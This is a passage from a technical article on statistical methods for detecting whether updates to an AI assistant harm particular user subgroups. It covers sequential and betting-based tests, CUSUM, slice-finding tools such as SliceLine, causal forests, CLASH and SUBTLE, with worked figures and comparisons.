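A monitor can also screen all the slices with a loose threshold, then test only the flagged ones on fresh data with a strict threshold. Microsoft reruns experiments on its search engine, Bing, when they appear to improve key metrics. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a gain with a p-value of 0.029 that was no longer significant in a second run with twice the traffic.

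With 200 slices and a 5% screen, about 10 unharmed slices and perhaps one harmed slice go on to the second test. That test has to correct for only 11 slices, so its threshold is about 2.8 instead of 3.7. The benefit depends on how much fresh data is available. For the five-point loss in a slice with 1,000 users per arm, the two stages together detect the loss about 76% of the time if the second test includes four times as many of the slice's users as the first. If it includes only as many as the first, they detect the loss about 33% of the time, whereas a single strict test on both samples combined would detect it about 55% of the time.

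The design therefore helps when the monitor can concentrate effort on the flagged slices, as with expert review. At the 47 hours per slice estimated earlier, reviewing conversations from all 200 slices would take more than 9,000 hours, while reviewing 11 would take about 500. The screen would have to use a quicker metric, and the experts would never see any harm that this metric misses.

The fresh data should come from newly randomised users. If one arm happened to get more people with difficult requests, reusing the same people would carry that imbalance into the second test. The operator has to keep both checkpoints running until the second test ends. For severe harms, it may be safer to stop the rollout as soon as the screen flags a slice.

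### Why the worst-looking slice is usually overestimated

Each slice's measured loss is its true loss plus chance error, so the slice with the largest measured loss has usually lost less than it appears to have. If an update harms none of 200 separate slices, each with 1,000 users per arm, the worst slice will still appear to have lost about five points.

Real harms also look larger than they are when detected, an effect known as the winner's curse. The slice with a true five-point loss passes the corrected threshold only if its measured loss is at least about 6.8 points, so every alarm for that slice overstates the harm. The measured loss averages about 7.8 points across those alarms, compared with about 5.7 at the uncorrected threshold, so stricter testing makes the exaggeration worse. The 20-point loss is barely exaggerated because it would pass either threshold almost regardless of luck.

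Fresh data gives a fair estimate as long as the monitor reports the second result alone instead of averaging it with the first. The monitor also shouldn't use the first estimate to plan the second test, because a test designed to detect a 7.8-point loss would have fewer than half the users needed to detect the true loss of five points.

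## Testing again and again while the system changes

The corrections for testing many slices assume that the monitor computes each p-value once, after a planned number of users. A team with a live dashboard looks many times as the data accumulate, and each look is another chance for z to pass 1.96 by luck. If an update has no effect and the team looks after each fifth of the data, the chance that at least one look shows a significant change is 14%, not 5%. With 10 evenly spaced looks it is 19%, and with 100 it is 37%. A team that never stops looking will eventually get a false alarm, because z keeps fluctuating and will at some point pass any fixed threshold.

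Medical statisticians deal with this by deciding in advance when to test. The O'Brien-Fleming design requires very strong evidence at first and less later. For five tests and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the thresholds for z are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. The last is barely stricter than the usual 1.96, so the early tests reduce power only slightly. All five thresholds correspond to the same difference between the two arms' running totals.

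*YEAST* (Kurennoy, Dodin and colleagues, 2024) sets a constant limit on the running difference, which the monitor can check after every event. If the update does nothing, a running difference that has just reached the limit is about equally likely to finish above it or below it. The chance of ever reaching the limit is therefore about twice the chance of finishing above it. To keep the chance of ever reaching it at 5%, the monitor sets the chance of finishing above it at 2.5%. This puts the limit at 1.96 standard deviations of the final difference, instead of the 1.64 used for a single check at the end.

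The researchers tried the test on a British online shop's records, splitting the customers at random 100,000 times. It raised a false alarm in 4.4% of the splits. That rose to 16.8% when they treated repeat orders from one customer as independent, which is the same mistake as counting an assistant's conversations instead of its users. When they cut order values in one arm by 20%, the test detected the loss 68% of the time, about as often as a single test at the end. Seven versions of tests that need no planned end detected it only 7% to 23% of the time. But the monitoring ran about a third past the planned number of orders, and if it had stopped on schedule, the test would have detected the loss only 45% of the time.

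A test with a planned end works for a checkpoint that the operator will replace in five hours. But a holdout that runs for as long as it is useful, or a slice whose traffic nobody can predict, needs a test that stays valid no matter when someone checks the results.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build such a test around an imaginary bettor who thinks a system is unfair and bets on the results of the audit as they come in. If the bettor gets rich, that is evidence of unfairness. The same construction works for an update that may have harmed a slice. The monitor pairs each member who received the old checkpoint with one who received the new checkpoint. Before seeing either result, the bettor stakes a fraction λ of their wealth on the old checkpoint doing better:

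new wealth = current wealth × (1 + λ × (old checkpoint's result − new checkpoint's result))

A result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and λ is between 0 and 1. If the update did no harm, the old checkpoint is no better than the new one on average, so no bet has a positive expected profit. A bettor who starts with 1 then has an expected wealth of at most 1 whenever the monitor stops, so the wealth is an e-value.

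An alarm can be raised when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. By Ville's inequality, if there is no harm, the chance that the wealth ever reaches this threshold is at most α. Suppose there is no harm and the bettor stops on reaching 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the expected wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, the starting wealth, which is impossible when no bet is profitable on average.

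Here are seven invented pairs from the slice whose success rate fell from 80% to 60%, with λ fixed at 0.5.

| Pair | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Failure | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Success | Success | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Success | Failure | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Failure | Success | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Success | Failure | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Failure | Failure | 1 | 1.69 |
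| 7 | Success | Failure | 1.5 | 2.53 |

A wealth of 2.53 is weak evidence. Six more wins without a loss would raise it to 28.8, above the threshold of 20, and trigger the alarm. The alarm would stand even if the bettor lost money afterwards. With these success rates, the bettor wins 32% of pairs and loses 12%, and reaches 20 after about 70 pairs on average. The chance of an alarm within 100 pairs is about 80%. A test with a single planned look needs about 80 users per arm for the same power, so when the harm is large, checking after every pair adds little to the number of users needed.

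Small harms are harder to detect because the right stake depends on the size of the harm. If the success rate had fallen only from 80% to 79%, a bettor who kept staking half their wealth would go broke, since wins would barely outnumber losses and each loss would take away more than a win adds. The best stake would be about 3%. Since the size of the harm isn't known beforehand, Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after each result, using only past results. They show that the expected time to an alarm then grows roughly as 1/δ², where δ is the true difference. The ordinary sample-size rule scales the same way.

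The bettor can also test for a loss larger than the operator has agreed to tolerate, by subtracting the tolerated loss from the difference in each bet. The bets are then profitable only if the actual loss is larger. If an optimiser decides who gets which version, the method of Chugg and colleagues allows the monitor to weight the results by the recorded assignment probabilities, but large weights force the bettor to stake less, which delays the alarm.

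Experiments on credit, census and insurance data compared betting with two ways of repeating an ordinary test on successive batches. Repeating the test without correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error rate with every batch prevented most of them, but usually took longer than betting to detect a real difference. The experiments audited classifiers on existing datasets, so they don't show how betting performs on a live product.

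Lindon and Kallus (2024) report in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* that a large streaming company uses their method to monitor all its active A/B tests. They don't name the company, but both work at Netflix. The method tracks when events such as support calls and crash reports arrive from each arm. The rate can vary during the day, but if the arms are equally large and the change being tested has no effect, the next event is equally likely to come from either arm.

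In one test on Android phones and tablets, engineers expected rewritten code to speed up playback, but a bug made playback crash, and support calls rose sharply. The method detected the difference almost immediately, but the fault was large and appeared in the total for the whole arm. Lindon and Kallus don't report how many harmful changes the method missed, or any results for slices.

### Many slices, with more arriving

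When the monitor tests a fixed list of slices, the Bonferroni correction raises the wealth threshold from 1/α to (number of slices)/α. For 200 slices and a 5% limit, the threshold rises from 20 to 4,000. Because wealth grows by multiplication, the data needed increases far less than the threshold. The slice with the 20-point loss would need about 180 pairs on average instead of 70.

To limit the false discovery rate instead, the monitor ranks the slices from highest to lowest wealth and flags the top k if the k-th has at least (number of slices)/(α × k). With five slices and α = 0.05, the thresholds are 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20. If the top two slices have wealth of 70 and 55 and the others have little, the monitor flags both, even though 70 is below the first threshold.

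Lin and colleagues use this rule when data are expensive and the experimenter must choose which hypothesis to sample next. A monitor could use their method to choose which slice's conversations expert reviewers should read. The method tracks how fast the evidence for each hypothesis is growing, adds random variation that is larger where little is known, and samples the hypothesis with the highest score. Once it flags a hypothesis, it stops sampling it, and further data never reverse the flag. The false discovery rate stays within its limit no matter when the experimenter stops.

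In simulations with 50 hypotheses, the method found more of the real effects than random sampling at the same budget. It also did better at finding the jokes with negative average ratings in a set of 140 and the watermarked texts in a set of 500. In the watermark test, always sampling the hypothesis with the most evidence so far worked better than the method at first because it quickly flagged the obvious cases, but it lost its lead when the harder ones remained. The drawback for harm monitoring is that reviewers spend their time on slices with large, obvious losses, so a team would have to reserve some hours for slices where even a modest loss is dangerous.

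A continuously optimised system has no fixed list. Each checkpoint creates a new hypothesis for every slice, and someone may add slices at any time. Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Experimentation*, deal with an experiment that never ends, in which the operator adds and drops versions whenever past results suggest it. Each new test receives a threshold when it starts:

threshold = 1 / (α × share × (1 + discoveries so far))

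The shares for all tests, including future ones, must add up to at most 1. For example, test number j can get a share of 1/(j × (j + 1)). With α at 5%, the tenth test then has a threshold of 2,200 if there have been no discoveries, and 440 if there have been four. The threshold can drop after discoveries because a false alarm makes up a smaller fraction of a longer list. The false discovery rate stays within α at every stage, provided that decisions to add or drop a version don't use future data.

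The researchers tested the method by simulating 18 months of experiments based on headlines from the website Upworthy, with up to ten versions running at once. The method found about 1,900 real improvements per simulation, 12% more than without the loosening and within 30% of a method given the true effects. Testing without correction gave a false discovery rate about ten times as high. In other simulations, the method had as much power with fewer participants as medical platform trials, which add and drop treatments under a plan written in advance.

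The method will probably help less in harm monitoring, because discoveries loosen its thresholds and there will be few of them if most updates are harmless. The headline data had many. Five slices and a new checkpoint every five hours make about 170 tests a week. With the shares above and no discoveries, the threshold after a year would be about 1.5 billion, and detecting the same harm would take about seven times as much data as in a single test. Other choices of shares shrink more slowly, but all must shrink. A team could start a new budget every quarter. The guarantee would then cover each quarter separately, which is enough for most teams because they plan their investigations over months. The main version of the method also assumes that each person takes part only once, but most users of an assistant come back. Sandoval and colleagues offer a second version for returning participants,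 which relies on assumptions about how long past treatments keep affecting them.

### When the version under test keeps changing

All these tests are straightforward when the new checkpoint stays the same. If the operator replaces checkpoints while the bettor keeps playing, and each is compared with the same holdout, the wealth measures evidence against the claim that no checkpoint so far has harmed the slice. An alarm is then evidence that some checkpoint has harmed the slice, but not necessarily the current one. Chugg and colleagues prove that their test will eventually detect a difference that appears and then persists. They don't guarantee detection if the difference later disappears, though it will usually trigger an alarm if it lasts long enough.

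Pooling also makes new harm harder to detect after a harmless period. Suppose a slice supplies 20 pairs per checkpoint, or about 670 a week, and its success rate is 80% in both arms. A bettor who always stakes half their wealth will lose nearly all of it within a week. If the 20-point loss then begins, the bettor will need about another week to bring their wealth back to 1. Reducing the stake after losses lessens the problem, but the monitor still needs a way to keep past good results from hiding new harm.

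The simplest approach is to restart the wealth at 1 for each checkpoint. An alarm then concerns the current version, which is the one the operator must decide whether to withdraw. But 20 pairs per checkpoint are too few, because even with a 20-point loss, the wealth would reach 20 for only about one checkpoint in ten. If harmful behaviour persists from one checkpoint to the next, as learned behaviour often does, restarting discards most of the evidence of it.

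Another option is to discount old evidence so that recent versions count most, for instance by keeping 90% of the logarithm of the wealth at each new checkpoint. But this limits how much evidence can build up. At 90%, the logarithm levels off at about ten times what an average checkpoint contributes, so a mild harm may never raise an alarm however long it lasts. Discounting also shrinks the bettor's past losses, which raises the wealth without a winning bet, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. The monitor has to find a suitable threshold by simulation.

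Change detection avoids the ceiling. In CUSUM (cumulative sum), the monitor tops the bettor's wealth up to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A long harmless period then leaves no losses to win back, and evidence can build up across any number of checkpoints once harm begins. But the top-ups add wealth that the bettor didn't win, so a false alarm will eventually happen. A threshold is therefore judged by the average time between false alarms and the time it takes to detect a real harm.

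The threshold is a lower limit on the average number of pairs between false alarms. Suppose a new bettor joins with 1 at every pair, and CUSUM tracks the richest bettor's wealth. Without harm, the bettors' combined wealth can't on average exceed the number who have joined. The alarm goes off when one bettor's wealth reaches the threshold, so on average at least that many pairs must have passed. The table applies this limit to the slice with 20 pairs per checkpoint and a stake of 0.5.

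| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Time to detect a 20-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | At least 1.5 weeks | About 1.5 days |
| 10,000 | At least 15 weeks | About 2 days |
| 100,000 | At least 2.8 years | About 2.5 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about half a day, so a high threshold is worth using when the harm is large. Monitoring many slices removes some of this benefit. With 200 slices of this size, a threshold of 100,000 guarantees an average of only about five days between false alarms across all of them. A stake suited to 20-point losses will miss much smaller ones, which need a second bettor with a lower stake.

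A monitor has good reason to run both a test that restarts with each checkpoint and CUSUM against a holdout, since they fail in different situations. The restarting test can catch a sudden failure in a large slice in time for the operator to withdraw the version responsible. CUSUM can catch harm that is spread over many versions or falls on a small slice. After a CUSUM alarm, the monitor still has to check whether the current checkpoint is harmful.

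### Outcomes that arrive late or that the system changes

Delays in observing harm complicate all of these tests. For example, the harm metric might be whether a beginner's code is found to have a security flaw within 30 days. If the monitor counts only the reports received so far, a version whose flaws surface sooner will look worse than one with just as many flaws that surface later. The comparison is fair if the monitor waits until both members of a pair have had their full 30 days. The monitor also has to set each stake before any news about that pair arrives, because a bet placed after seeing an early report is not fair.

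Waiting for the outcome keeps the test valid, but any alarm will concern versions that the operator replaced long ago. For harms that are slow to appear, the monitor can run the test on a faster measure, such as an automatic scan of the code for known flaws, and use the delayed outcome to check whether that measure is reliable.

Monitoring is harder when the system changes the outcome used to judge it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied algorithms that warn of complications such as septic shock. When a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents the complication, the warning looks like a mistake. The monitor could use only data from untreated patients, but these are mostly people the algorithm rated as low-risk, and who goes untreated changes as doctors come to trust the algorithm more or less.

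They solve this by checking whether untreated patients with a given predicted risk still have complications at the same rate as before, instead of tracking the overall error rate. This works if, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded traits, treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it, or if the bias from any such relationship stays constant. They use a version of CUSUM with limits that keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period at about 10%.

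In simulations by Feng and colleagues, too much trust in the algorithm could hide its failures. When doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%, and the algorithm had deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of the affected patients were left untreated. Similarly, if an assistant refers users in distress to a human, reviewers who read only the conversations it finished itself would miss many of the most serious cases. Feng and colleagues mention randomly giving some patients no algorithmic advice, where ethical, which would serve the same purpose as a holdout.

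Retraining also interfered with detection. After a large change in the patients' risks, continual retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller change, the alarm went off less than half the time, often because retraining had corrected the algorithm first. In real hospital data on nausea after surgery, a fixed algorithm triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed accurate and correctly triggered none. But if retraining corrects a harm before there is enough evidence to trigger an alarm, the harm people have already suffered is never flagged.

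The method requires the operator to use separate data for updating the model and for monitoring it. If one patient's outcome both changes the algorithm and counts in the test, later predictions depend on earlier results in a way that can invalidate the error rates. The operator of an assistant could exclude a random share of users from training and monitor only those users. If the share is the same in every group, the mix of people the model learns from stays the same.

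## Searching recorded attributes for harmed groups nobody named

The tests described so far require someone to name each slice in advance. An update might harm people over 65 who write in Portuguese on old phones, a group that probably nobody thought to name, even though the operator may have recorded all three attributes. A computer can check every such combination. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical assistant records ten attributes with five values each. Single attributes define 50 groups, pairs define 45 × 25 = 1,125, and triples define 120 × 125 = 15,000, for a total of 16,175.

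A Bonferroni correction for 16,175 tests raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 4.7, so the true loss must be about 5.5 standard errors (4.7 + 0.84) for the test to have 80% power. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% with that power requires roughly 300 users per arm, compared with about 80 for a single planned test. If all attribute values are equally common and each arm has 50,000 users, a three-attribute group has about 400 users per arm, so the search would probably find a loss of that size. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% requires about 4,200 users per arm, and only the one-attribute groups are that large.

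The size of the groups limits the search more than the number of tests does. Allowing a fourth attribute increases the number of groups to 147,425 but raises the threshold only to about 5.1. At that threshold, detecting a 20-point loss would require about 350 users per arm, but a typical four-attribute group has only 80.

Because the groups overlap heavily, a threshold of 4.7 is stricter than necessary. Randomly relabelling the users would give a lower one, though the gain may be modest. In an HIV drug trial, *ATHOS* (2026), a method for overlapping subgroups, confirmed a benefit in 188 of 221 patient groups, while Holm's method confirmed 179. *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots* (2026) offers another option, which is to plot every group's effect against its size, in this case for 1,408 groups, and mark the range expected if everyone responded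 alike.

### Searching without checking everything

Checking every combination of attributes becomes slow as the number of attributes grows, because a brute-force search goes through all the records for each combination (*HiBug2*, 2025). Slice-finding tools save time by skipping parts of the search.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe one such tool, Slice Finder. It starts with one-attribute slices and compares the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, inside and outside each slice. It reports a slice if the difference is statistically significant and the effect size is large enough:

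effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

Suppose the loss is 1 for a failed task and 0 for a completed one. After the update in the running example, the harmed 2% fail 40% of the time and everyone else fails 19% of the time, which gives an effect size of 0.47. This is just above the threshold of 0.4 used in several of the experiments.

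Once Slice Finder reports a slice, it leaves that slice whole and divides the remaining ones by a further attribute, until it has found as many as the user asked for. To limit false discoveries it uses α-investing, in which each test uses part of an error budget and each discovery restores some of it. Slice Finder uses the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that the large slices it tests first are the most likely to yield discoveries. If those early tests find nothing, as they usually would when most updates are harmless, little of the budget is left for later tests.

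The shortcut can also hide the group being harmed. If old phones have a high failure rate only because of users in Brazil, Slice Finder reports old phones and never checks the Brazilian users of those phones separately. A variant that uses a decision tree divides users into groups that don't overlap, so after splitting them by country it will have trouble finding a problem that affects one device in every country.

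Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, avoid the first problem by ranking all slices on a single score:

score = α × (slice's error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all records / slice's records − 1)

Here α sets how much weight errors get relative to size. A narrower slice can't contain more records or more errors than the broader slices it lies within. SliceLine uses this to calculate the highest score any subdivision of a slice could reach, and skips all the subdivisions if that score is too low to place among the top slices. Unlike Slice Finder, it is therefore certain to find the top-scoring slices within its search limits.

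SliceLine can miss small harmed groups, depending on its settings. With α at 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments, the harmed 2% would score about −1.4 and go unreported, because SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores. The group would appear only if α were above about 0.98. By default, SliceLine also ignores slices with less than 1% of the records, which would exclude the typical three-attribute group in the earlier calculation.

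Speed is less of an obstacle. On a cluster of computers, SliceLine searched 192 million advertising records for combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes. Only 209 of the 76 million attribute values were common enough to consider. But when attributes were strongly correlated, combining them barely shrank the groups, and the researchers had to stop at three or four attributes. A newer tool, *Divisi* (2025), gives up exactness so that analysts can get results quickly and adjust the search as they go.

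### High error and harm from an update

These tools look for slices where a model currently does badly, whether or not the latest update caused the problem. They would rank a group high if its success rate was 60% both before and after the update, but would miss a group that fell from 95% to 80%, because 80% is about average.

Chung and colleagues suggest comparing two models by running both on the same records and searching for slices where the second has the higher loss. This works for a model that labels photographs, but not for an assistant whose success depends on how people react to its replies.

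With random assignment, the monitor can instead compute the difference between the two arms within each slice. SliceLine's score-based shortcut doesn't work for this difference, because it relies on a slice's total error never growing as the slice gets narrower. A treatment effect can grow, so discarding a broad slice that shows no change could miss a harmed group masked by gains elsewhere in the slice. The monitor can still safely skip slices that are too small, and a computer can easily test all 16,175 remaining slices.

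### Estimating the effect for each kind of user

Listing combinations is awkward when attributes such as age or past activity have many possible values. A causal forest finds cutoffs from the data, using many decision trees, each grown on a random part of it. Each tree splits users to separate those with different treatment effects, for example first at age 65 and then by device. In each final group, it compares users who received the new checkpoint with those who received the old one. The forest combines the trees into an estimated effect for every user, with a standard error.

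The forest can't distinguish between people with the same recorded attributes, so its estimate is an average for all of them. If half the people with a certain profile lose 20 points and the other half gain one, the forest will at best estimate a loss of 9.5 points for everyone with that profile.

Causal forests can also analyse data without random assignment, but they must then estimate each person's chance of receiving the new version, and a poor estimate can seriously bias the results. In an A/B test with equal arms, that chance is 50% for everyone. Adam and colleagues recommend giving the forest this known value so that it doesn't fit a pattern that isn't there.

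### Why fresh data must confirm the group

Xie and colleagues warn that an analyst can always find groups whose measured effects are far from the average, even if the differences aren't real. If an update harms nobody, the worst of 16,175 independent groups will still have a z of about −4. For a group with 400 users per arm, that is an apparent loss of about 11 points. Testing the same users again as if someone had named the group beforehand gives a p-value below 0.0001, but only because the search covered so many groups.

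The usual remedy is sample splitting, in which the monitor uses data from some users to find groups and data from the rest to test them. *Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries* (2021) explains that valid error control requires the information used to select a group to be independent of the information used to test it. *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) adds that using the same data for both steps can make the results for different subgroups depend on one another, which violates the assumptions of the standard Benjamini-Hochberg method.

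Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how much checking patterns in a second sample reduces false findings. They shuffled the errors in a language model's answers to 115 benchmark questions, so any pattern found was false. Their own method reported at least one false pattern in 23% of the shuffled datasets when it used half the questions, and in 8.5% when the pattern also had to reappear in the other half. For Benjamini-Hochberg, the figures were 4.6% and 1.4%.

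On the real answers, SliceLine found groups of questions with high error rates, but none of the 41 properties that Repantis and colleagues tested passed their checks. The model's errors may still have followed a pattern, because with so few questions, error rates had to differ by about 46 percentage points between two groups for their method to confirm the pattern 80% of the time.

Splitting the data also reduces power. Suppose the harmed slice has 300 users per arm and has lost 20 points. Testing all 16,175 groups at once with a strict threshold has about an 80% chance of detecting the harm. If the monitor instead searches half the users, takes the ten worst groups and tests those on the other half, the chance is roughly 60%, assuming the groups behave independently. The strict test is better when the monitor can list every group and correct for all of them. Splitting is worth the lost power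 when the search is too flexible for its comparisons to be counted, as with a causal forest.

Cross-fitting wastes less data. The monitor divides users into, say, five parts, trains the forest on four, predicts effects for the fifth, and rotates until everyone has a prediction that didn't use their own outcome. *Chiseling* (2025) instead lets the analyst refine a subgroup in stages and test it along the way without invalidating the result.

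### Weighting the test towards people who may be harmed

Adam and colleagues built a method called CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously) to stop an experiment when it harms an unknown group. Its null hypothesis is

effect on the harm metric ≤ 0 in every group

where a positive effect means harm. An ordinary stopping test checks only whether the average effect is positive. This is why, in the simulation described at the start, such a test stopped the trial less than 20% of the time when the treatment strongly harmed 10% of participants.

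At each planned check, CLASH first estimates the harm to each participant with a causal forest or a similar method, using cross-fitting. It then converts the estimate into a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 − Φ((δ − estimated harm) / standard error)

Here δ is the smallest harm worth detecting, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The weight is roughly the probability that the update harmed this person by more than δ. With δ set at two points, four hypothetical users would get these weights:

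| Estimated harm (points) | Standard error (points) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | more than 0.99 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.42 |
| −1 (a gain) | 2 | 0.07 |

CLASH then runs a weighted version of whichever stopping test the investigator prefers. For a test based on z, the formula is

weighted z = (weighted average harm with new version − weighted average harm with old) × √W / (√2 × σ)

where W is the sum of the weights in each arm and σ is the standard deviation of the harm metric. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary test of the average. If the weights are 1 for harmed people and 0 for everyone else, it is a test of the harmed group alone.

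The weights don't have to be perfect. Suppose they pick out the harmed 2% in the running example but also equally many people who gained a point. The measured loss falls from 20 points to 9.5, but z is still about 7. As data accumulate, the weights approach 1 for harmed people and 0 for the rest, provided that δ is below the smallest real harm and the forest's estimates become accurate. The protection against false alarms also depends on large samples.

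The simulated trials used to test CLASH had 4,000 participants and up to three early checks. In the main setting, the harmed minority was the 12.5% of participants who had all of three yes-or-no attributes. CLASH stopped the trial much more often than a test of the average when the minority was harmed, and no more often when nobody was. For large harms, it did as well as a test that was given the minority's membership. Its advantage was smaller when the harmed group was 25% of participants and mostly disappeared at 50%, because harm to half the participants also shows up in the average.

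In the real A/B test with 500,000 participants described at the start, CLASH signalled harm after 40,000 participants, while the test of the average needed 60,000. That gap depends partly on the order in which people arrived. When the researchers shuffled the order 1,000 times, CLASH stopped after an average of 57,200 participants and the test of the average after 64,420, so CLASH needed about 11% fewer participants instead of a third fewer. A test confined to the worst-hit region stopped after an average of 48,500.

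The A/B test was also an easier problem than monitoring small groups. The update made the average worse too, so no average gain hid the harm. The only attribute was region, with eight values, so CLASH didn't have to search combinations of attributes.

An alarm that some group is being harmed is also more reliable than the accompanying list of which groups are harmed. At the 40,000-participant check, regional estimates correctly showed the worst harm in Region 1. But they also showed a significant benefit in Region 4, where the full data later showed a small harm, and a significant harm in Region 6, where the full data showed no clear effect. An operator who withdrew the update only where it looked harmful then would have kept it running in Region 4.

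CLASH helps little in very small experiments. With 200 participants, neither it nor the ordinary test was likely to stop a harmful trial, because no check included more than about 20 members of the harmed group. The standard errors are then so large that most people get middling weights, like the third user in the table, and the weighted test becomes much like a test of the average. CLASH had an advantage over the ordinary test with 400 participants, and a wide one with 1,000.

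Too many attributes cause a similar problem. With 4,000 participants, CLASH still beat the ordinary test when there were 100 attributes but performed poorly with 500. Adam and colleagues recommend discarding the less useful ones first. A monitor should choose which to discard without looking at the outcomes used in the test.

### SUBTLE and later tests

An earlier method, SUBTLE, comes from Yu, Lu and Song (2021), in *Online Testing of Subgroup Treatment Effects Based on Value Difference*. They designed it to detect whether a new version benefits any group, but it can look for harm if the monitor reverses the sign of the outcome. It then estimates

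value difference = average over all users of (expected harm if positive, otherwise 0)

In the running example this is 2% × 20 points = 0.40 points, the amount the harmed slice subtracted from the overall average. The majority's gains count as zero, so they can't cancel the loss.

SUBTLE processes users in batches. It uses earlier batches to predict which users the new version affects, tests that prediction on the next batch, and adds the result to a running measure of evidence that the monitor can check after every batch. It never uses the same outcome both to choose a group and to test it. In simulations with up to 2,300 users, SUBTLE raised false alarms in at most 1.5% of the main experiments, against a limit of 5%. It detected the largest effects 90% to 99.9% of the time, but the smallest only 27% to 59%.

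In comparisons by Adam and colleagues, CLASH generally did better than SUBTLE, especially for medium-sized harms, although the two were about equal in one setting with ten attributes. In the real A/B test, SUBTLE needed 80,000 participants, more than the ordinary test of the average needed. Adam and colleagues suggest that the metric's very uneven distribution may be the reason. An advantage of SUBTLE is that it allows a check after every batch, whatever the schedule, while CLASH allows this only when paired with a stopping test that does.

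A monitor has to check what each test's null hypothesis is. *A New Framework for Online Testing of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (2020) describes SUBTLE's predecessor, which tests whether the new version has any effect on anyone. When Yu and colleagues simulated a version that made some users worse off and nobody better off, the older test signalled an effect in up to 70% of experiments, while SUBTLE correctly reported no benefit in over 99%. A monitor who used the older test to look for harm would get false alarms from updates that only helped people.

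The same caution applies to *A Penalized Online Sequential Test of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Fang, Chen and Liu, 2024), whose null hypothesis is also that the update affects nobody. The method handles many attributes by penalising complicated models, so attributes with little influence drop out. It uses a fixed cutoff even though it checks repeatedly, so a monitor should measure the false-alarm rate on simulated harmless updates before relying on it.

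Another difficulty is that Yu and colleagues don't guarantee that SUBTLE stays valid when traffic shares change, as happens when an optimiser sends more users to the version that seems to suit them. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2021) designed the test in *An Online Sequential Test for Qualitative Treatment Effects* for this case. Its null hypothesis is that the new version benefits nobody, so, as with SUBTLE, a monitor can use it to look for harm by reversing the outcome.

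*Online Individualized Treatment Selection under Partial Feedback* (2026) turns the test into a rule for assigning versions. Each arriving user keeps the old version unless the evidence suggests that the new one will do better for someone like them, and the rule updates as results come in. But the operator learns less about how the new version affects users who seldom receive it, and these may include the people monitoring is most meant to protect.

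### Choosing a method

For a system with about ten recorded attributes, the strict test of every combination is a good default because it is simple and identifies the harmed group. Searching all 16,175 groups after each of the 34 checkpoints in a week raises the threshold only from 4.7 to about 5.3, but each checkpoint needs enough users of its own. If it has too few, the monitor can run the search once a week against a holdout. CLASH is more useful when the attributes are too numerous or too finely graded to list and the first priority is deciding whether to stop. None of these methods can find a group that the recorded attributes don't distinguish.

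| Method | Attributes | Data | Random assignment needed? | Meaning of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test of every combination | About ten, up to three at a time | About 300 users per arm in the group, for a 20-point loss | Yes | The update harmed this group |
| Slice Finder or SliceLine | Dozens, a few at a time | By default, SliceLine needs 1% of records in a slice | No | This group has many errors, whatever the cause |
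| Causal forest, then a test on other users | Dozens | Thousands of users, some held back for the test | Preferably; otherwise the chance of receiving each version must be known or well estimated | The update harmed the group that the forest found |
| CLASH | Up to about 100 | Worked with 1,000 users in simulations; took 40,000 or more in a real test | Yes | The update harmed some group |
| SUBTLE | Up to 20 in the main simulations | About 2,000 users in simulations; 80,000 in a real test | Yes, with fixed shares; if shares change, the test by Shi and colleagues | The update harmed some group |
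| Test by Fang and colleagues | Many, if only a few matter | Small batches | Yes | The update affected someone, for better or worse |

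## Auditing every group that a class of rules can describe

A system can look fair on each attribute separately and still be very unfair to people with certain combinations of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical system that approves only black men and white women, in a population where all four combinations of race and gender are equally common.

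| Approval rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Audits by race and by gender can each find no difference even when half the population has no chance of approval. Checking combinations of attributes would reveal this problem, but there are soon too many to list. If an operator records 100 yes-or-no attributes, and a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore each one, the rules describe about 5 × 10⁴⁷ groups, compared with 16,175 in the earlier search. Other rules can't be listed at all, such as "a weighted sum of age and past activity is above some cutoff", because the weights can take any value. Kearns and colleagues therefore look for the worst group in a whole class of rules without listing every group.

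### Searching for the worst group

The auditor's problem is to find the rule g, in a class of rules G, that maximises

(share of users in g) × (loss in g)

In the original work, the second factor is the gap between the group's rate of approvals or false positives and the overall rate. A monitor comparing checkpoints can instead use the drop in the group's success rate caused by the update. For the harmed 2% in the running example, that drop is 20 points, so the product is 2% × 20 points = 0.40 points.

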